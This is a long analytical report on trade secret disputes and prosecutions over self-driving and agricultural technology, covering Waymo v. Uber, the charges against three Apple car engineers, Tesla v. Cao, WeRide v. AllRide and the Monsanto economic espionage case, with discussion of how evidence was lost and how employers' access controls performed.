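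Levandowski said he then watched a shredding company in Oakland destroy the discs. Stroz could not confirm this. Nobody at the company recognised his photograph. The company had a receipt for five discs dated 14 March, but the customer had paid cash and the signature was illegible. Levandowski also told Stroz that he had not opened the files on the discs after January 2015, well before the main download. But Stroz found signs that he had used the storage unit holding the discs to back up his laptop, which last connected to it on 8 March 2016. The discs may therefore have held much newer files than he described.

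Waymo argued that the report proved Uber had known about the files before it bought the company, according to Axios' *The due diligence report at center of Waymo-Uber case* (2017). According to Nicas' *Key Filing Made in Fight Between Alphabet, Uber* (2017), Uber replied that its lawyers had received the report before the purchase, but Kalanick and the board had not. Bill Gurley, a former director, testified that he would not have approved the deal if he had read the report. One of Waymo's lawyers said Gurley also testified that Kalanick had told the board the report "came back clean".

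Uber's reply is unconvincing about what the company knew. In April 2016, as Uber prepared to sign the purchase agreement, its outside lawyers asked for and received interim findings from Stroz, including redacted notes of Levandowski's interview. Kalanick had heard about the discs from Levandowski himself. Uber had a stronger case that it had not used the secrets. It insisted that Google's secrets "are not and never were at Uber", as quoted in Jalopnik's *Uber Hired Driverless Car Engineer Despite Uncertainty*, and Stroz had found nothing to contradict this. Stroz's investigators had examined the devices of people joining Uber, before they joined, and had no reason to examine Uber's lidar designs.

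### Late evidence and two postponements

Alsup had set the trial for 10 October 2017. After the Federal Circuit's ruling on 13 September, Waymo received the Stroz material in one very large delivery and asked for more time. On 28 September Magistrate Judge Corley learned that Uber had just found another collection of Levandowski's from Ottomotto, containing about 15,000 emails and 85 gigabytes of other documents. Uber handed it over, and Alsup postponed the trial to 4 December.

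On 22 November Alsup received a letter from federal prosecutors, who had interviewed a former Uber employee, Richard Jacobs, during a criminal investigation. In a 37-page letter to Padilla dated 5 May 2017, Jacobs's lawyer had accused the company of serious misconduct, including hacking, corporate espionage, deliberate destruction of evidence and abuse of legal privilege. Uber had paid Jacobs a settlement and never mentioned his lawyer's letter to Waymo, despite months of demands for evidence.

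Alsup told Uber's lawyers that he could no longer trust their words, according to ITPro's *Uber vs Waymo*, and postponed the trial again, to 5 February 2018. Uber's spokeswoman responded that Jacobs had testified he was not aware of any theft of Waymo's trade secrets. Jacobs's letter suggested that Uber might well hide evidence, but he could not supply the missing evidence himself.

In January, Alsup ruled on how much the jury could hear about Uber's alleged litigation misconduct. His 38-page *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018) criticizes both companies.

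Alsup found that Uber had expected this lawsuit from January 2016 and should have preserved evidence from then on. Uber now denied having foreseen it, a reversal Alsup mocked as deserving an Academy Award. Earlier, to keep the Stroz report confidential, Uber had insisted that everyone involved in the Otto purchase was preparing for exactly this lawsuit.

Uber did not dispute that a good deal of evidence was permanently lost. This included hundreds of text messages between Levandowski, his co-founder Ron, Kalanick and Nina Qi of Uber, as well as Levandowski's and Ron's records on the workplace chat service Slack, the five discs, and emails from Tyto, the lidar company that Otto had bought. Uber argued that the lost texts would have concerned ordinary business and that it had acted in good faith. Alsup said Uber could make those arguments to the jury. He also found that Uber had broken a court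 order by not revealing what it knew about the discs until June 2017, 15 months after Kalanick had heard about them.

Waymo also wanted to tell the jury that Uber staff had used messaging services that automatically delete messages. Alsup allowed this as a possible explanation for why Waymo had not found more evidence, but he also let Uber point out that Waymo's staff used such services. On the allegations of spying, Waymo could show that Uber had collected technical information about Waymo's cars, and Uber could answer that its methods were legitimate and that Waymo did the same.

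Disappearing messages are hard to weigh as evidence. If Uber had used Waymo's secrets and concealed it, Waymo would have found a few suspicious similarities and many missing records, but it might have found much the same if Uber had used nothing and merely kept poor records. Alsup let Waymo use the gaps to explain the weakness of its case, but Waymo still had to prove misappropriation with other evidence. Under the law, he could also tell the jurors to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to Uber if he found that Uber had destroyed it to keep it from Waymo. He saw considerable grounds for finding such intent but put off the decision until Waymo had presented its evidence at trial.

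He criticized Waymo nearly as sharply. He wrote that it had "whined" at every turn, often without good reason, and had buried its best examples of Uber's misconduct under trivial ones. Waymo had asked to tell the jury about 23 failings in how Uber handled evidence, and he excluded many of them. Some concerned material that Uber had no power to obtain, and one was that Uber had produced many documents late. He wondered whether Waymo could prove its case at all, because it had spent so much effort on matters with little connection to its trade secrets.

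### The trial and the settlement

By then the case had narrowed considerably. Otto Trucking had won its removal from the case before trial, the patent claims were no longer at issue, and only eight of the 121 alleged trade secrets remained, all of them concerning hardware.

The jury trial began on 5 February 2018, and Kalanick was among the witnesses. The companies settled early on 9 February, just before the fifth day of the trial. Uber agreed to give Waymo 0.34 percent of its shares, worth about $245 million at a company valuation of $72 billion. It also promised not to put Waymo's confidential information into its hardware or software, and the two companies would jointly hire an independent software expert to check that it kept this promise. Fortune (2018) noted that the mention of software was unexpected in a case about hardware.

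ITPro had reported the previous October that Waymo wanted $1 billion, a public apology and an independent monitor. Waymo received about a quarter of that amount, none of it in cash. The expert's role was fairly close to that of a monitor. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, published a letter instead of an apology.

In that letter, *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement*, Khosrowshahi (2018) expressed regret and accepted that Uber should have handled the purchase of Otto differently. He acknowledged that Waymo employees might have left with Google files, but he did not believe that any trade secrets had reached Uber or that Uber had used any of Waymo's proprietary information in its self-driving technology. In August 2019, after the indictment, he went further, but only about the files. *Uber CEO Says It 'Sure Looked Like' Levandowski Took Google's Files* (Newcomer and Chang, 2019) reported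 his remark that "it sure looked like" Levandowski had taken information.

The jury never reached a verdict, so no court decided whether any of the eight items was a trade secret or whether Uber had used one. Alsup's findings on Fuji remained provisional, and he never ruled on whether Uber had destroyed evidence on purpose. The settlement amount is not conclusive either, because Uber had reasons to pay even if it had used nothing. A loss could have led to a permanent ban on parts of its lidar, and the trial was exposing its executives' conduct to the public. Waymo had reason to accept less than it wanted if it doubted that it could prove use.

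In November 2019 Uber told investors in its quarterly report that the software expert had made an "adverse" final finding on certain functions in its self-driving software, according to 9to5Google (2019). Android Central's *Uber suggests it is open to paying Waymo for self-driving car technology* reported that Uber expected it would probably have to pay Waymo a licence fee or change the software. Waymo said the findings "further confirm" that Uber had misappropriated its software, and Uber declined to add to its filing, according to NDTV.

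The expert's finding is the best evidence that something of Waymo's ended up in Uber's technology, because both companies chose the expert and Uber itself disclosed the result to investors. But Uber did not name the functions or explain how the expert judged them. The finding also concerned software, so it does not show whether Uber's lidar used any of the eight hardware secrets that Waymo took to trial.

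## The charges against three Apple self-driving engineers, 2018 to 2024

Apple was also trying to build a self-driving car, and it too lost files to its own engineers. Two of them left the project in April 2018, two months after Waymo and Uber settled. The FBI arrested a third in January 2019, the day before he was due to fly to China. Prosecutors charged all three under section 1832, the ordinary commercial offence. This meant they had to prove what each engineer intended, but not what a competitor had done with the files, which Waymo had struggled to prove.

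Only Xiaolang Zhang has pleaded guilty. Jizhong Chen pleaded not guilty. Weibao Wang flew to China almost five years before the charges against him became public, and he remains there.

### Who could open Apple's files

Apple has never publicly acknowledged that it was building a car, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) in *AirDrop偷走機密 蘋果造車洩密案*. Outsiders first learned the size of the project, known as Titan, from the case against Zhang. FBI agent Proudfoot (2018) described the project's security in a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*.

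To reach the project's databases, an employee had to log in to Apple's private network and be "disclosed", Apple's term for having permission to know about the project. Someone already on the project had to sponsor the employee's request to be disclosed and give a business reason, and an administrator approved or refused it. Disclosed employees had to apply separately for the databases, unless they were "core" employees working on the project full time. In 2018 Apple had disclosed about 5,000 of its more than 135,000 full-time employees, and about 2,700 of those could open at least one database. The core group had about 1,200 people in January 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *Second Chinese Apple employee arrested for stealing self-driving car secrets* (2019).

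Disclosed employees also attended secrecy training in person. Trainers told them that relatives should not have access to project information and that they must not store Apple's files on devices outside their personal control. Zhang attended the training two days after he started work.

These precautions are good evidence that Apple took the "reasonable measures" trade secret law requires, but they are much weaker as protection against theft. Apple had shut out 98 percent of its workforce, but it still had to trust 2,700 people, a very large number. If each of them had a one in 1,000 chance of taking files in a given year, Apple would expect two or three thefts a year and have only about a 7 percent chance of a year without one. With 100 people on the list, that chance would be about 90 percent.

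### Xiaolang Zhang

Zhang joined Apple in December 2015. He designed and tested circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors, and as a core employee he had broad access to the databases. He took paternity leave from 1 to 28 April 2018 and travelled to China with his family. On 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to move back to China, where his mother was in poor health. Later in the meeting he said he would be working for XPeng, a Chinese electric car startup then also known as XMotors.

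The supervisor thought Zhang was being evasive and asked someone from Apple's product security team to join them. Zhang handed over two iPhones and a laptop. Apple immediately disabled his network access and badge, and began reviewing his records the next day.

The logs for a database of technical documents recorded 3,390 rows of activity by Zhang on the weekend of 28 and 29 April, compared with 1,484 in the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018. His daily rate that weekend was roughly 300 times his usual one. In another database he generated 581 rows on 28 April alone, nearly as many as in the whole of the previous month. A row in a log is not necessarily a file, so these figures do not establish how many documents he took.

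Security cameras had also recorded Zhang entering the project's hardware and software labs on the evening of Saturday 28 April and leaving within an hour with a keyboard, some cables and a large box. Proudfoot wrote that Zhang admitted taking circuit boards and a server before his leave began, so the cameras probably did not record that theft. Some later accounts, including *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022), report that the cameras caught him with those items.

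Apple's investigators interviewed Zhang on 2 May. He denied having been on the campus during his leave until they told him they knew he had. He then admitted that he had taken two circuit boards, a Linux server and data from the databases. He had sent the data to his wife's laptop by AirDrop, Apple's wireless system for sending files between nearby devices. He said he had taken the hardware because he had been discussing a transfer within Apple and it might help him in the new job, and the data because the subject interested him and he wanted to study it. He went home and came back in under an hour with the laptop, the server and the boards.

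One folder on the laptop held about 40 gigabytes. Apple's forensic team told the FBI that about 60 percent of the data on the laptop was "highly problematic". Many news reports gave a figure of 24 gigabytes, which appears to be 60 percent of 40. That figure is only approximate, because the 60 percent referred to the whole laptop and Apple had not finished examining it.

FBI agents searched Zhang's home on 27 June. He told them he had moved the files because he had to give back his Apple laptop and wanted to be able to use them later. This was more damaging than what he had told Apple, because he also said he was now working for XPeng at its office in Mountain View, California. On 7 July the agents learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to China for that day, and they arrested him at San Jose airport after he had gone through security. He had a return ticket, which casts some doubt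 on the common description of the trip as an attempt to flee, although he had told Apple that he planned to move his family to Guangzhou, where XPeng has its headquarters.

He first pleaded not guilty, and the court released him on a $300,000 bond with electronic monitoring, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018).

Prosecutors based the charge on just one file from this material, a 25-page PDF containing the electrical schematics of one circuit board. The PDF was marked as Apple's confidential property, and only certain disclosed employees could open it. Prosecutors would have to prove that each item they charged was a trade secret, and they probably chose a single file because a jury can follow that argument far more easily for one drawing than for 40 gigabytes of mixed documents. Waymo had similarly narrowed its case,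 from 121 alleged secrets to eight at trial.

On 22 August 2022, Zhang changed his plea to guilty on the single count. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022) record that Judge Edward Davila ordered the plea agreement sealed, so Zhang's public admissions are limited to the plea and what he told Apple and the FBI in 2018.

Davila sentenced him on 5 February 2024, more than five and a half years after the arrest. Law360 reported that prosecutors had asked for a year in prison to deter other Silicon Valley employees. Davila gave him 120 days, three years of supervised release and no fine, and ordered him to pay Apple $146,984, an amount both sides had agreed on.

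The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) partly explain the short sentence. At the prosecutors' request, Davila lowered the offence level by two under section 5K1.1 of the sentencing guidelines, which rewards defendants who give substantial help in investigating or prosecuting someone else. It is not public whom Zhang helped them investigate or prosecute. Davila also granted a variance, which is a sentence outside the guideline range based on factors such as the defendant's history. The variance may well have made more difference. For a first offender at level 17, for example, a two-level reduction lowers the range only from 24–30 months to 18–24 months.

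Davila noted that Zhang had no other convictions and recommended a minimum-security camp near San Jose, where his family lived. He let Zhang stay free until 19 June. He also ordered Zhang to forfeit items that agents had seized, including papers on Titan and documents marked as belonging to two chip companies, Marvell and TSMC. It is unclear how Zhang got the chip companies' papers, and prosecutors did not charge him over them.

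林 reported that XPeng afterwards denied obtaining any confidential Apple information from Zhang. Zhang also told Apple that he had not passed the data on. Prosecutors did not charge XPeng. Proudfoot's statement does not contradict the company's denial, but it is poor evidence either way because it describes a search of Zhang's home and his wife's laptop, not of XPeng's systems. Tesla later sued another engineer who had left for XPeng.

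On 27 February 2024, three weeks after Zhang's sentencing, Apple told its staff that it was cancelling the car. Zhang had pleaded guilty to stealing part of a product that Apple never sold, but this does not affect his guilt. Since 2012 the law has covered secrets related to a product "intended for use in" commerce, and in 2018 Apple still intended to sell the car. The cancellation does show how hard it would be to put a figure on Apple's loss.

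### Jizhong Chen

Chen, an electrical engineer, joined the project's hardware team in June 2018, a few weeks before Zhang's arrest. He also took the secrecy training. The account below comes mostly from press reports of the FBI's complaint against him, and no court has tested the allegations.

On 11 January 2019, another Apple employee saw Chen taking photographs with a wide-angle lens in a secure area that housed the project, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese man Jizhong Chen 'stole Apple's future-car secrets for company in China'*. The colleague reported him to security, as Laursen confirmed in *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets* (2019). Chen then let Apple's security staff search his personal computer, according to iClarified's *FBI Accuses Chinese National of Stealing Autonomous Vehicle Trade Secrets From Apple* (2019).

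Investigators reportedly found more than 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics, and about a hundred photographs taken inside an Apple building. Chen's managers had put him on a performance improvement plan, which often comes before a dismissal. He said he took the photographs to support applications for other jobs at Apple. 林 reported that Chen called the backed-up files "insurance" in case Apple fired him.

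Apple suspended Chen after learning that he was seeking work with a Chinese competitor. Laursen reported that the competitor was believed to be XPeng again. Chen told Apple that he was going to China to visit his ill father. The FBI arrested him the day before his flight, and he was free by 25 January after posting $500,000 in cash and property.

If Chen's explanation is true, it might be a defence. An employee who keeps files to bargain with his employer, or to defend himself in a dispute over his dismissal, has broken his contract but may not have intended to benefit a competitor. The job application makes the explanation harder to believe. So does the number of files, because it is hard to see how thousands of engineering documents would help with a poor performance review. A jury would have to decide what he intended, and no report of a trial has appeared.

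In August 2022, three and a half years after his arrest, he still had no trial date and had the same lawyer as Zhang, according to Hearing. 林, writing in November 2026, reported his plea as not guilty and gave no outcome for the case.

Apple told the FBI that disclosure of the material would be "enormously damaging" (CNN, 2019). The Justice Department had started its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, two months before Chen's arrest, and some coverage treated him as a spy. Prosecutors charged him only with theft of trade secrets and did not accuse any of the three engineers of acting for a foreign government.

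### Weibao Wang

Wang was the last of the three to face charges, although he left Apple before Zhang did. He had joined in March 2016 as a software engineer on the project's annotation team, which wrote algorithms to speed up the labelling of real-world objects.

In its indictment of Wang, the US Department of Justice alleges that he accepted a job in November 2017 with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars, and did not tell Apple for more than four months. On 3 April 2018 he emailed his supervisor to resign, with 16 April as his last day. He did not say where he was going, even in his exit interview.

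In May, after Wang had left Apple, the company reviewed the access logs of the project's databases and found that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his final days there. The timing suggests that Zhang's case prompted the review, since Apple had started examining Zhang's activity on 1 May, but prosecutors have not said so. Agents searched both men's homes on 27 June.

Wang was at home during the search and told the agents that he had no plans to travel. At 8:34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, and his plane left San Francisco at about 11:55. According to prosecutors, later analysis of his desktop computer and external drive showed how much material he had, including the project's entire source code. The agents did not yet have these results when he left, which may be why they did not arrest him.

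According to the indictment, someone had last opened most of the files on Wang's drive after he left Apple, while he was working for the new employer. That is stronger evidence of use than prosecutors described in Zhang's case, but opening a file at home does not show that its contents were used in a competitor's car.

A grand jury indicted Wang on 11 April 2023, and prosecutors made the charges public on 16 May. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring such a charge. The earliest of the alleged April 2018 thefts was on 14 April, so the indictment came three days before the deadline, which may explain the timing. Prosecutors could also argue that the five-year period stopped running when Wang fled.

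The indictment has six counts, one for each group of secrets. Four cover the car's planning, tracking and architecture software, as the project's engineers had designed it by April 2018, and another covers descriptions of its hardware. The remaining count, for the entire source code, is dated 11 August 2016. Wang had then been at Apple for five months and did not accept the other job until 15 months later, so prosecutors may find it hard to prove that he already meant to benefit someone else. But the same count also charges him with possessing the code knowing that it was stolen, so they could rely on what he did with it later. Agents recovered a version from around the time he left, so he may have taken a copy in 2016 and kept it up to date, but the indictment does not explain this.

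The list of files also shows how much a single employee could access. Wang helped label objects, but he allegedly left with the software that plans the car's movements and with details of its power supply. Zhang designed circuit boards, and the documents he downloaded covered the battery system and the suspension mounts. Apple checked carefully whether employees needed to know about the project, but it seems to have checked much less carefully whether they needed particular files.

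Wang could receive up to 60 years in prison if he is returned to the United States and convicted on every count, according to MacRumors' *Another Former Apple Employee Charged With Stealing Car Secrets for China* (2023). That is very unlikely while he stays in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. In May 2023 he was working for Jidu, an electric car company backed by the Chinese internet company Baidu, according to a CNBC report cited in Asia Financial's *Ex-Apple Engineer Who Stole Tech For China Now At Baidu*. Jidu was founded in 2021, so it cannot be the unnamed company in the indictment that hired him in 2017.

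### How well checks on departing employees worked

Apple detected copying much faster than Google, which took 299 days to find Levandowski's download. But Apple was still too late to stop any of the three engineers from making copies.

| Engineer | What drew Apple's attention | When Apple looked | Material on personal devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | An evasive resignation meeting | The day after he resigned, three days after the downloads began | About 40 GB, of which he admitted stealing one 25-page file |
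| Chen | A colleague who saw him taking photographs | Within days of the photographs, up to seven months after any earlier copying | More than 2,000 files and about 100 photographs (alleged) |
| Wang | A review of access logs | Two to six weeks after he left, 21 months after the earliest alleged theft | The entire source code and other files (alleged) |

*USA v. Wang*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, takes a more favourable view of Apple's controls. It argues that the case shows the value of reviewing access logs, because Wang escaped only hours before he would probably have been caught. The review led investigators to him and allowed Apple to learn what it had lost. Without it, nobody might have found out about the files. But it took place after his last day at Apple, and it did not stop him from opening the files at his new job or leaving the country.

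Apple also treated Wang differently from Zhang, in a way that rewarded silence about where an employee was going. Zhang named a competitor, and Apple shut off his access during the meeting. Wang named nobody and evidently kept his access for much of his two weeks' notice, which is when prosecutors say he took most of the files. Apple could have closed that gap by cutting off every employee's access on the day they resigned, but it would have lost two weeks of work and a proper handover. Even that would not have stopped Zhang, who did nearly all his downloading before he told his supervisor he was leaving.

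To stop Zhang, Apple would have needed an alarm that went off while he was still an employee in good standing. Such an alarm seems feasible based on his logs, because he was using one database at hundreds of times his normal rate on a weekend while on leave. Google would have had more trouble detecting Levandowski this way, because its server sent a full copy of everything to anyone who logged in.

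But if an alarm went off wrongly for one person in 1,000 each working day, 2,700 people would produce about 675 false alarms a year, and the security team would have to pick out two or three real thefts among them. The alarm would also miss anyone who copied files slowly. Apple caught Chen because a colleague noticed a camera. If he built up his 2,000 files evenly over seven months, he took about 14 per working day, which could easily pass for normal use.

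Apple's more recent exit procedures still depend heavily on the departing employee's cooperation. In a lawsuit against OpenAI and two former employees, also before Judge Davila, Apple (2026) says it asked a departing engineer, Chang Liu, to sign a confidentiality reminder, schedule an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his devices, and that he did not respond. Apple also alleges that he kept a company laptop that could still reach sensitive files after he left in January 2026 (The News International, *3 things former engineer 'took' From Apple, per OpenAI lawsuit*, 2026). If that is right, Apple failed to take back Liu's laptop and end his access, which it had done with Zhang within a single meeting in 2018. OpenAI has countersued, accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's hardware information through employees who returned to Apple, which Apple denies.

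## Cases over stolen source code and algorithms, 2017 to 2022

XPeng's US arm, XMotors, hired from Tesla as well as Apple. Guangzhi Cao left Tesla's driver-assistance team for XMotors in January 2019, and Tesla accused him of taking the team's source code. By then WeRide, a self-driving startup, was suing its former managers over code. The FBI was also investigating a scientist who had copied a farming algorithm from a subsidiary of Monsanto, the seed and pesticide company.

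### Source code compared with hardware drawings

A drawing of a lidar board shows where every part goes, but a competitor still has to buy the parts, find a manufacturer and write software to interpret the signals. A competitor with a complete copy of the source code and suitable hardware might have a working program within days.

Code also records decisions that nobody can see by looking at the car. When a self-driving car comes up behind a slow truck, for example, the code specifies how far ahead the car starts measuring the truck's speed, how long it follows, and how slow the truck must be for the car to pass. Each of these numbers may come from months of road tests, and older versions of the code show which numbers the engineers tried and abandoned.

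Source code alone may not be enough to reproduce a system. Software that interprets radar signals is written for a radar in a particular place on the car, so a thief may have to copy the hardware layout too. If part of the system is a trained neural network, the source code describes how to build and train it, but engineers usually store the weights separately.

Copied code is also harder to find in a competitor's product than copied hardware. Waymo's experts could examine Uber's lidar and recognize the position of a diode. Code stays on the competitor's servers, where the owner of the original usually can't see it without a court order. Engineers also change code constantly, so the owner needs to get the right version. If someone copied the text directly, a comparison can be close to conclusive, because two teams are very unlikely to make the same spelling mistakes in their comments. The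 comparison may show very little if engineers read the original code and then wrote their own.

### Tesla's Autopilot code

Tesla kept the team behind Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, physically apart from other staff. It also barred employees from storing confidential files on outside services such as iCloud, according to *Hazards of the Digital Age*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe. Cao uploaded Autopilot code to his personal iCloud account anyway. Tesla said he had copied more than 300,000 files and directories and had backed up sensitive projects throughout his employment, from 2017 to 2019.

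Courthouse News reported that Tesla became suspicious when Cao resigned abruptly without telling anyone he had accepted a job at XPeng. Tesla's forensic analysts found that he had begun deleting files from his work laptop and clearing his browser history weeks before he left. Tesla sued Cao, but not XMotors, in March 2019 (Tesla, 2019). Steptoe argues that Tesla's security mostly worked, because the company sued within two months of his departure. That seems generous, since he had been making copies for up to two years.

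In his reply to the court that July, Cao admitted the upload but denied that it was theft, according to Engadget's *Former Tesla employee admits to storing Autopilot source code* (2019). He said he had "done precisely nothing with Tesla's IP" and that managers routinely let employees keep sensitive work files on personal devices. If managers did allow this, it weakened Tesla's position, because an owner that does not enforce its own rules may fail the "reasonable measures" test.

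Cao also said that he had deleted the iCloud copies before leaving, and had smashed a thumb drive of Tesla material with a hammer and flushed it down a toilet. Tesla answered that deleted iCloud files stay accessible for at least 30 days by default, and called the thumb drive story "unbelievable". The story is odd, but it is weak evidence of whether Cao used the material, because an engineer who feared a lawsuit might destroy a drive whether or not he had shared what was on it.

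To find out whether XMotors had the code, Tesla demanded XMotors' own self-driving software, and XMotors objected. In May 2020, the judge in *Tesla, Inc. v. Cao*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ordered XMotors to produce its source code and change logs because they were relevant to whether Cao had disclosed Tesla's secrets. A later order provided for a neutral third party to review the code.

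TechNode's *Tesla denied access to grand jury materials for ex-Xpeng engineer* (2020) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria refused two requests from Tesla. He rejected a request for material on the former Apple engineer whom prosecutors were then pursuing because he thought it might interfere with the criminal case. He also rejected a request for images of the work computers of several executives, including XPeng's chief executive, because they worked for XPeng's Chinese operation rather than XMotors. Tesla could therefore compare code but could not search everywhere that Cao's copies might have gone.

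Tesla and Cao settled the case in April 2021, on the deadline for Tesla to ask for a ruling without a trial. Cao admitted copying the code, apologised, and paid Tesla an undisclosed amount, which Ren described as a token payment in *Tesla drops law suit former engineer ending theft allegations*. XPeng said it had developed its system independently.

InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* reasoned that Tesla would have sued XMotors if the comparison had turned up Tesla's code. The lack of a suit is good evidence that Tesla found no direct copying, since XPeng could have paid far more in damages than Cao. But someone at XPeng could still have learned from the files, because a code comparison can easily miss borrowed ideas.

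### WeRide and the missing emails

WeRide removed its chief executive, Jing Wang, in January 2018. It alleged that Wang then founded a competitor, AllRide, and recruited Kun Huang, WeRide's head of hardware technology, and that Huang secretly worked for AllRide while still at WeRide. Judge Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later sentenced Zhang, reviewed the evidence in *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020).

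On 24 July 2018 Huang opened WeRide's source code repository and, a few hours later, logged in to AllRide's Microsoft account. A week later he and WeRide agreed that he would leave on 13 August, because he had been trying to recruit colleagues. WeRide alleged that on 7 August he copied folders from a shared work laptop to a USB device. The same day he deleted files from that laptop and wiped another. Investigators found that three USB devices had been connected to the shared laptop that summer. Huang returned one and said he knew nothing about the other two.

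On 22 October, ten weeks after Huang left, WeRide sent an investigator to a public AllRide recruiting event and found its first sign that AllRide was using its technology. Huang showed a video of a car driving without a safety driver, stopping for pedestrians and changing lanes to pass a slower vehicle. WeRide's expert witness, Matthew Walter, concluded that AllRide could not have developed these abilities independently in so short a time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did. Walter thought this position unusual, and WeRide's perception software needed the radar to be there.

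WeRide sued in November. On 22 March 2019 Davila barred AllRide and Huang from using or disclosing WeRide's alleged secrets, and from destroying evidence. WeRide had not yet seen any of AllRide's code, and WeRide's experts had found none of the ten alleged secrets on the USB device they examined. Davila relied instead on the pattern of copying and deletion, the speed of AllRide's progress and the position of the radar. Alsup had refused to bar Uber from using any of Waymo's alleged secrets, even though Waymo had inspected Uber's lidar.

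AllRide made its code available in July 2019. A comparison should have resolved much of the case, but the two sides disagreed about whether this was the code that had driven the car in the video. Yahui Liu, an AllRide engineer, had testified in June that the car measured the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead and changed lanes if that vehicle was going too slowly. Walter examined the code and found that it could not make such decisions.

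Liu then said that the car had relied on waypoint files, lists of coordinates that direct a car to set places at set speeds. This did not fit what Liu had said in June, and AllRide had not kept the files. If the explanation was true, the car was following something close to a script, and AllRide's technology was less advanced than the video suggested. That would also have weakened WeRide's argument that only stolen code could explain the car's performance.

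Documents on Huang's devices also conflicted with the code's change logs. The documents named two staff as the "owners" of crosswalk detection, but the logs showed no substantive work on pedestrian detection by either of them. AllRide said the two were interns who had made only minor changes, and its expert found no sign of tampering in the code or the logs. Davila did not think this settled the matter, because the logs were derived from the code whose authenticity was in doubt.

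He inferred much less from the code than WeRide wanted. He found only that the discrepancies raised serious questions that nobody could now answer, and did not find that the code was fake or that AllRide had destroyed the real version. AllRide's engineers had sent Huang and Wang weekly reports naming the files they worked on, which would probably have confirmed or refuted AllRide's account. But AllRide had lost the reports from before November 2018 because it had set its email server to delete everything older than 90 days.

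AllRide said it had chosen that setting to save a few hundred dollars a month. It left the setting on until June 2019, nearly three months after the injunction, and could produce only 348 intact emails from July to October 2018. It also deleted email accounts used by Wang and his wife, who owned its parent company. Huang traded in a working laptop for an Apple gift card on the day WeRide sent Wang a warning letter. Just before he had to hand over his AllRide laptop, he altered more than 1,000 source files on it, and experts on both sides found that the remaining code did not work.

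AllRide proposed that the judge tell the jury it could assume the lost emails were unfavourable. Davila thought this far too weak, because AllRide could still present its version of events and WeRide would have nothing to rebut it with. On 16 April 2020 he struck out the defendants' answers to the lawsuit and directed the clerk to enter a default against Wang, Huang and AllRide. They could no longer contest liability, so WeRide did not have to prove that AllRide had used its code. Davila also ordered them to pay WeRide's costs of dealing with the destruction.

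The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Competitors Resolve Trade Secrets Case Colored by Staggering Spoliation* (2020) that the companies settled, so Davila never reached the question of damages. The case formally ended on 8 May 2020, according to the consultancy DisputeSoft.

### The Nutrient Optimizer

Haitao Xiang worked as an imaging scientist at Monsanto and its subsidiary The Climate Corporation from 2008 to 2017. The subsidiary sold farmers an online platform that included the Nutrient Optimizer, which advised them on how much nitrogen to add to their fields. Xiang downloaded an 86-page PDF describing the Nutrient Optimizer to his work laptop in February 2016 and later took it, according to St. Louis Magazine's *Haitao Xiang was a quiet scientist at Monsanto*. Someone saved the files to his micro SD card between 1:18 and 1:40 a.m. on 10 June 2017, the night after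 his last day. His flight from Chicago, the first leg of a trip to Shanghai, left at 7:50.

Monsanto had already alerted the FBI. After Xiang resigned in May, its security staff had looked through his web history and found Google searches such as "as evidence to accuse me". The FBI had no warrant, so it turned to customs officers, who can search luggage at the border without one. The officers seized Xiang's devices at the airport and let him board (Loken, 2023, *United States of America v. Haitao Xiang*). Within two weeks the FBI had found six suspicious documents, and Monsanto confirmed they were its own.

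When Xiang made the suspicious-looking Google searches, he was apparently drafting an email asking a government scientist to leave his Monsanto work out of a letter of recommendation, in case Monsanto used the letter against him. He was hiding a job application, and the searches had no obvious connection with copying the PDF.

The memory card was strong evidence of theft, but to prove economic espionage, prosecutors also had to connect the theft with a foreign government. They relied largely on Xiang's emails. In June 2015 he had sent his résumé to the Nanjing Institute of Soil Science and asked to join the Hundred Talents Program, through which China recruits scientists working abroad. The institute is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. In a 2016 email quoted by The Washington Times (2022), he proposed to build a fertiliser management platform there using big data. According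 to *China Caught Stealing Ag Tech* (Clayton, 2019), prosecutors alleged that he could deliver what he was offering only by duplicating the Nutrient Optimizer.

The institute accepted Xiang and told him to start on 12 June 2017, two days after his flight. Prosecutors had no comparable evidence against the Apple engineers. Zhang was leaving for XPeng, a private company, while Xiang's new employer was part of the state.

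The FBI arrested Xiang while he was visiting his family in Missouri, as he had done several times since the airport search, and a grand jury indicted him on eight counts in November 2019. In January 2022 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and admitted that he had intended the secret to benefit the academy and the Chinese government. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage Conspiracy*, an FBI official said there had been fewer than two dozen economic espionage convictions nationwide because state sponsorship is so hard to prove.

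In April 2022 the judge sentenced Xiang to 29 months in prison and a $150,000 fine. Xiang had already spent 29 months in custody, according to DTN's *Prison Sentence for Ag Technology Theft* (2022). The guideline range was 10 to 16 months, although Monsanto said the research had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The calculation must have used a far smaller loss, because even $200 million would have put the bottom of the range above 11 years for a first offender who pleaded guilty. The Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2023, finding that the officers had reasonable suspicion for the search.

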